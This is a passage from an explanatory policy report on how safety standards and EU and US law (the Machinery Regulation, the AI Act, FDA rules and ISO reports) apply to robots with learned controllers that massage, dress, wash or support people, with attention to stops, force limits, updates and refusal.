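Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in South Korea, thinks the revision misses a more basic problem. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety depends on the person as well as the robot, because the robot changes what the person does, which in turn changes what the robot senses and does next.

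Suppose a massage robot's policy has learned to press harder on stiff muscles. A nervous customer tenses up under the pressure, the sensors register a stiffer muscle, and the policy presses harder still. Every push may be below the force limit, and both the policy and the customer are reacting normally. A test on a rubber back wouldn't reveal the problem because rubber doesn't tense up when pressed.

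According to Lee, ISO acknowledges hazards such as unpredictability and wrong decisions, but has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise between person and robot. He also rejects the usual engineering solution of restricting where and with whom the robot may operate. Homes normally contain children, pets, clutter and elderly residents, so a humanoid that is safe only without them isn't much use there.

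Lee's criticism is strongest on who sets the baseline. A committee has to decide whose way of walking counts as normal and how much risk is acceptable. Lee points to an argument that older people, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the working groups that make these choices. A learned policy adds to the problem because its training data also contain a baseline. Lee notes that companies reportedly pay workers around the world to record their chores, and he thinks such data reflect the variety of home life. That is probably true of kitchens and furniture, but the recordings would contain few examples of a frail person being lifted or washed.

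Part of the criticism is too strong if it applies to the whole revision. The draft has binding performance requirements for safety functions, and ISO has published a separate report on test methods, though manufacturers may justify using other tests. Enforcement is mostly up to governments, because ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The criticism does hold for the narrower problem of how a person and a robot affect each other. Prather similarly argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that standards must "guide behavior, not just hardware".

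### Is a fixed safety layer enough?

A defender of ISO 13482 could reply that a standard should set goals and leave the methods to engineers, and that rules about neural networks written in 2014 would be useless by now. A manufacturer can put a fixed layer of limits and stops beneath the policy and have that layer certified. If the layer keeps the robot safe whatever the policy commands, the standard needn't mention training data or updates.

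*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a safety system for humanoids made of certified parts outside the robot's own controller. The researchers could evaluate that system by established methods, but they don't claim to have certified the robot's side of the stop. The remaining problem, which they call the "fail-passive gap", is that a balancing humanoid can't safely lose power. The system also supervises a robot near people in a partly enclosed industrial workspace, not one holding a patient.

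For massage, the reply works fairly well. A fixed layer can cap the force and speed, and limit how long the tips press on one spot. The cap would also end the spiral with the nervous customer, but only once the robot had reached the cap. The main weakness is that the right limit depends on the body part, and the robot locates body parts with a camera and software that may be learned. If the customer slides 10 cm towards the foot of the table after the scan, a layer that relies on the scan could apply the back's limit to the neck.

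Ordinary engineering can solve most of that. The face rest holds the head in a known place, so a mechanical stop can keep the tips away from the neck, and a switch in the rest can halt the arms if the head leaves it, both without depending on the policy. Health screening and a stop button within the customer's reach are still necessary. With these safeguards in place, an assessor could reasonably approve the robot without examining the network in detail, as long as the customer can use the button.

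Dressing is a harder test of the fixed layer. Suppose a sleeve catches on a man's thumb, 60 cm from his shoulder, and the layer allows a pull of 15 newtons. Pulling along his outstretched arm hardly turns the shoulder, but pulling backwards at a right angle to the arm puts a torque of 9 newton-metres on the shoulder, nearly as much as the weight of an average man's arm exerts when held out sideways. A healthy shoulder can easily withstand that, but one weakened by a stroke may not.

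The layer could set a lower limit for sideways pulls, but it would then depend on a learned tracker to locate the arm under the cloth. A very low limit in every direction would remove the need for a tracker, but the robot would often stop before the sleeve was on. ISO defines contact as zero distance between the robot and an object, which doesn't help much here because the robot is touching only the sleeve. An assessor would have to treat the sleeve as part of the robot for the rules on contact to make sense.

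A fixed layer also can't detect whether the sleeve has tightened because the man is trying to get out of it. He could press a button with his free hand, but someone who can't press one would depend on a network that recognises refusals. The stop would then depend on a learned component, and the manufacturer could no longer claim that the layer works regardless of what the networks do.

The defence therefore holds for limits on force, speed and reach, which a fixed layer can enforce without any information about the policy. It doesn't justify leaving out refusals, updates or the range of people in the tests, because ISO could set goals for these too. ISO could require manufacturers to give the person being touched a way to refuse that they can physically use, to state which kinds of people they tested the robot on, and to repeat the affected tests after an update. An engineer could meet the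 refusal requirement with a button, a sensor or a neural network, but would have to show that it works.

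## What do other standards and laws add?

A robot arm that massages someone's back can fall under three different sets of rules, depending largely on what the company sells it for, even if its motors and software stay the same. The arm's purpose also matters under ISO 13482, which excludes medical devices.

### One massage arm, three products

Suppose a company sells such an arm in the European Union, and a trained network sets its path and pressure. If hotels buy it as a wellness machine, the main law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) explains that the regulation never uses the word "robot" but covers most robots because they have motors and linked moving parts.

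If the company sells the same arm for home use, the Machinery Regulation may not apply. It excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules, and international standards already treat electric massagers as household appliances. The exclusion doesn't cover electrically operated furniture, so building the arm into a motorised massage table might bring it back under the Regulation. Exempting the home version would be odd, because a customer at home may be alone with the arm, while a hotel has staff who can stop it.

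If the company claims that the arm treats back pain, the arm becomes a medical device. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, then applies to it more directly than to the hotel version.

| Sold as | Main EU product law | EU rules on AI that performs a safety function |
|---|---|---|
| A wellness machine for hotels | Machinery Regulation | In the Machinery Regulation, with more due by 2 August 2028 |
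| A household massager | Low-voltage or radio equipment rules | None in the low-voltage rules; the AI Act may apply through the radio rules if an outside body must assess the arm |
| A treatment for back pain | Medical Device Regulation | The AI Act itself, from 2 August 2028 |

A medical claim doesn't always lead to closer regulatory scrutiny. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts powered massagers for minor muscle aches in its lowest risk class, and companies can normally sell them without prior FDA review. The FDA wrote that category for much simpler machines than a robot arm with a learned controller that selects where to press.

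### Stopping and force under the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation requires a control that brings a machine safely to a complete stop. Power to the motors must then go off. If a machine has to stay powered while it is stopped, its control system must monitor and maintain the stop. A humanoid that pauses while holding a patient could use this option.

The Regulation requires an emergency stop to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and allows it to trigger protective movements where necessary. For a robot that lifts people, this is more useful than simply requiring the power to be cut, because those movements could include lowering the patient onto the bed. The Regulation exempts machines for which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. The maker of a humanoid that falls over when stopped might try to claim this exemption,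 but that would be a poor reason to leave a patient without an emergency stop.

The rule on power failure is harder for a humanoid to meet. Losing power must not lead to a hazardous situation, and a balancing robot that slumps onto the person in its arms clearly creates one. If the state of the art doesn't yet allow a design to meet a requirement in full, the Regulation requires it to come as close as possible. How close a humanoid must come will depend on standards that don't exist yet.

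Releasing an emergency stop button may permit a restart but must not cause one. After other stops, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. So a bathing robot that paused because a woman said "not there" could go back to her stomach a minute later without breaking this rule, as long as its sponge was physically harmless.

The Regulation sets no maximum contact force. It requires manufacturers to prevent contact that could lead to accidents and to take account of the psychological stress people may feel when interacting with a machine. Mahler explains that EU product law normally sets goals and leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies. For robots that press on frail people, the standards don't yet give force limits, so manufacturers have to justify their own.

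### When does a learned stop need outside approval?

The European Union lets most machine makers assess their own products. But it requires an outside assessment for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for similar systems built into a machine. The assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved for this work.

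According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), a notified body examines only the embedded learning system, not the complete machine. It could approve a network that detects collisions without examining the policy that moves the arm.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term includes a network that stays fixed after training. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does, on the grounds that the behaviour evolved during training and the resulting network is just as unpredictable whether or not it keeps learning. If so, most learned stops would need a notified body. The opposing view is that a network with frozen weights isn't evolving in any ordinary sense.

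Some of the Regulation's wording supports the narrower reading, such as the requirement that the manufacturer's risk assessment cover hazards that are foreseeable as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour after it goes on sale. But the lawmakers' reasons for the stricter rules support Intertek's reading. Mahler quotes those reasons as "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen network can be as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that is still learning.

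The European Commission's official guide could settle the question, but it is incomplete. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account of the work, reports that experts approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering topics such as vibration and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI-based safety functions by October, three months before the law takes effect.

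A feeding arm might use a frozen network to stop the fork when it predicts that the person doesn't want the bite. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer can approve this network itself. On Intertek's reading, a notified body has to examine it, but only if stopping the fork counts as a safety function. The Regulation defines risk in terms of injury and damage to health, so a network that only ends unwanted but harmless contact may not need outside assessment on either reading.

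A company could also present the same network as a convenience feature. A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act makes the provider's intended purpose central to deciding whether a component performs a safety function. Its introduction says that functions solely for user assistance or convenience don't count as safety functions. But the new definition still includes any component whose failure endangers someone's health. If a person with a weak swallow relies on the network to keep food away while they cough, it should count as a safety component even if the company markets it as a convenience.

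### Limits on learning after sale

A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". For a massage arm, this could cover the back and legs but not the neck, and the company would have to build the arm so that it could not move there, whatever it learned. The control system must also prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while it learns. A policy may therefore adjust its stroke to each customer, but it may not learn to exceed a force limit that protects them.

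Mahler points out that users often decide what a robot does and where, so its task can't be entirely fixed at the factory. Consent can't be entirely fixed there either. When the woman in the bath refuses to have her stomach washed, the area she permits shrinks, but the space the manufacturer defined stays the same. The Regulation doesn't require the robot to also follow her boundary.

The record-keeping rules come close to giving an accident investigator what they would need to trace a fall or a missed stop to a particular network. Manufacturers must make it possible to log each version of the safety software for five years after its upload, so a company that updates weekly would accumulate about 260 logged versions. For software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines, data on safety-related decisions must remain available for one year.

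But these records exist only to show an authority that the machine complies. Mahler notes that other laws might require a company to disclose them, but the Machinery Regulation gives an injured person no right to see them. The decision log covers the safety system, so it might not include the policy's choices.

The Regulation treats updates more loosely. A "substantial modification" is a change that makes a machine more dangerous, calls for new protective measures, and was not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer. A scheduled update that makes a massage arm press harder is planned, so it falls outside the definition. The manufacturer must still keep the product compliant, but nobody outside the company necessarily checks the new policy.

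### A stop button for the person in charge

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. The overseer must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This wording suits robots that hold people because it requires the stop to end in a safe state.

The stop button in Article 14 is for whoever oversees the system, which in a care home would probably be a member of staff. The article doesn't require one for the resident the robot is washing.

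A learned controller in a product generally counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product also needs an outside assessment. Mahler gives the example of an emergency stop that uses machine learning. A policy that only proposes where a massage arm should press, with a conventional limit on the force, probably wouldn't qualify under the machinery rules, although it determines nearly everything the customer feels. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on the classification, which Ahmadi and Haas (2026) describe as clarifying existing duties without adding new ones. The draft predates the July amendment, so companies should be careful about relying on its account of machinery.

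That amendment changed how Article 14 applies to robots. Until then, a learned safety component in a machine was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, stopped the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

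EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French occupational safety body, stresses that the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. After the change, the maker of a learned stop should have to go through one assessment instead of two. But the matching requirements may not apply until more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect. In the meantime, the Regulation's existing rules will govern oversight of a new care robot. These already require that people can correct a self-evolving machine at all times to keep it safe. Mahler considers this requirement similar to Article 14, though the two laws differ in detail.

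Article 26 of the AI Act, which makes organisations that use high-risk AI assign its oversight to competent, trained people, may not carry over. The Commission has to reflect the design requirements, including Article 14, and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, but it does not have to reflect Article 26. A manufacturer might therefore have to provide a stop button for an overseer, while the same package of rules would not require the care home to appoint that overseer. National law on care homes or workplace safety could fill that gap, but the rules would then differ between countries.

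The Machinery Regulation contains the closest thing in EU product law to a rule about refusal. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must "respond to people adequately and appropriately", and the law mentions words, gestures, facial expressions and body movements. A robot that keeps washing someone who has turned away and said no hardly meets this requirement, so an assessor could use it to insist that the robot react to refusals.

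The rule is a weak basis for a right to refuse, though, because it appears in a list of ergonomic principles whose stated aim is to reduce strain on the operator, and the woman in the bath isn't the operator. It also doesn't specify that the robot should respond to "no" by stopping. Mahler suggests that robots may need to communicate differently with patients and family members than with operators, which would be a good starting point for a standard on consent.

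### Medical devices in Europe

Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices, confirms that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to these devices after the July 2026 change. The law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* gives 2 August 2028 as the compliance date for most devices with AI in them. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a Commission proposal of December 2025 that would also exempt medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, while letting the Commission add specific rules later.

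Unlike most machinery rules, IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, requires a way to release the patient quickly and safely after a breakdown, a power failure or an emergency stop. Stopping the motors of a rehabilitation exoskeleton therefore isn't enough if the patient remains trapped in it. Similarly, a patient lying face down under a massage arm sold as a treatment would need to be able to get out if the arm's brakes locked.

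IEC 80601-2-78 adds requirements for robots that physically interact with patients to restore, assess or support their movement. It would apply to a robot that retrains a stroke patient's arm, but not to one that washes the same arm as part of everyday care, even though both robots could use the same motors and policy, and the arm could spasm during either task.

### The FDA's controls on exoskeletons

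The FDA regulates powered leg exoskeletons for people with paralysed or weakened limbs as medium-risk devices. Makers must meet special controls, including software validation, mechanical tests, clinical testing that records harmful events, and a training programme. The training matters because many of the injuries described earlier involved fragile bones or skin rather than a fault in the exoskeleton.

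The FDA's controls require manufacturers to test a manual override "if present", but they don't require the device to have one. They also set no maximum torque, which is reasonable because a torque that helps one wearer stand could injure another. The company must show that the device's safeguards work under the expected conditions of use. If the company expects only steady walking and tests a learned controller only on that, the results provide little evidence of how the controller will respond when a wearer halts suddenly in mid-step.

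### Approving updates in advance

A significant change to a medical device normally needs a new FDA review, which is awkward for software that improves every few months. To avoid repeated reviews, a company can write a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can release updates that follow the plan without applying again.

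Suppose an exoskeleton maker wants to retrain the network that estimates the wearer's own hip torque. Its plan might read as follows:

- The network may change, but the torque limit, the stop circuit and the intended patients may not.
- Each new version must be at least as accurate as the old one on recordings from 50 wearers, and for no single wearer may its error grow by more than 1 newton-metre.
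- The company will test every version on the stop conditions, including sudden halts and stumbles, and will withdraw it if any test fails.

These numbers are only examples. The second rule would block an update that improves average performance but makes the network much worse for one person. An update that raises the torque limit or adds patients with severe spasticity would fall outside this plan and could need a new application.

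The FDA's route covers weekly updates more fully than any of the other rules, because an outsider examines the tests before the company runs them. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a provider has documented in advance, but that provision isn't on the list of articles that the Commission must reflect in the Machinery Regulation. The FDA's route also has a limit that matters for massage robots. A company must attach its plan to an FDA application, so it can't use this route for a device that can go on sale without one.

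### Guidance on machine learning in machines

A designer of machines with learned controllers might start with ISO/TR 22100-5, a six-page technical report from 2021 that explains how to include machine learning in an ordinary machinery risk assessment. ISO notes in the introduction that the subject hadn't been part of machinery safety until then.

The report applies to learning "designed to act within specific limits". A massage policy would fit that description if a separate controller capped its force and reach. The report excludes learning that is designed to go beyond specified limits and could have unpredictable effects. It also excludes safety systems that use AI, such as safety sensors. A network that recognises refusals and stops the arm may well be such a system, so the report probably leaves out learned stops, which are the harder part of the problem.

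ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report, covers AI inside safety functions. It classifies uses of AI by how directly they affect safety, and AI methods by how well existing safety standards apply to them. A network that decides when to stop a feeding arm would fall into the most demanding class of use, because it makes a safety decision automatically. A network that only chooses which piece of food to pick up next would fall into a much less demanding class, as long as it can't interfere with the stop.

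The classification is useful because it forces a company to state what it relies on the network to do. But it comes from a technical report, which isn't binding. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, meant to turn this guidance into requirements. Until machinery law recognises such requirements, a manufacturer and an assessor have to agree on how much testing a learned stop needs.

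### Service robots and humanoids

UL 3300 is a North American safety standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. A humanoid that greets visitors or fetches drinks fits this list. If the same humanoid also helps someone out of a chair, its maker would have to check whether the standard covers that task, because a certificate for fetching drinks is not evidence that the robot can hold a person safely.

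ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance to stay upright. It covers industrial robots, so a care humanoid would need either a different standard or a careful argument that the same tests are valid when the robot is holding a patient. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports on a guide for manufacturers that reviewed five ISO texts on the safety of humanoids and legged robots. None of the five texts had been published when the guide was written, four months before the Machinery Regulation takes effect.

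The IEEE's work on humanoids is at an earlier stage. Prather and Keller's study for the organisation recommends where standards are needed but doesn't set limits that a company could test against. It mainly covers how to classify humanoids, how to measure their stability and how they should interact with people. Touch involves both stability and interaction. A humanoid that leans on someone's shoulder to regain its balance might pass a stability test because it stayed upright, even though the person had to hold it up.

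### The rules compared

The table compares each rule with four needs of a person being touched by a robot. Entries marked "Unchecked" still need to be confirmed against the full text of the standard or draft.

| Rule | Stop control | Force limit | Control of updates | Withdrawal of consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Required, with some exceptions for emergency stops | Must prevent dangerous contact; no figure | Version log and limits on self-made changes | No explicit rule; some machines must respond "appropriately" to people |
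| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Required for the overseer | None | Yes, including for changes documented in advance | No stop for the person being touched |
| IEC 60601-1 and IEC 80601-2-78 | Safe release of the patient after a stop | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| FDA exoskeleton controls | Test any manual override | No figure | Software validation | None |
| FDA change control plans | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, through tests agreed in advance | Not covered |
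| ISO/TR 22100-5 | Excludes safety systems that use AI | Unchecked | Covers only learning within set limits | Unchecked |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance on AI in safety functions | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| UL 3300 | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| ISO 25785-1 (in development) | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| IEEE humanoid study | Recommendations only | Recommendations only | Unchecked | Unchecked |
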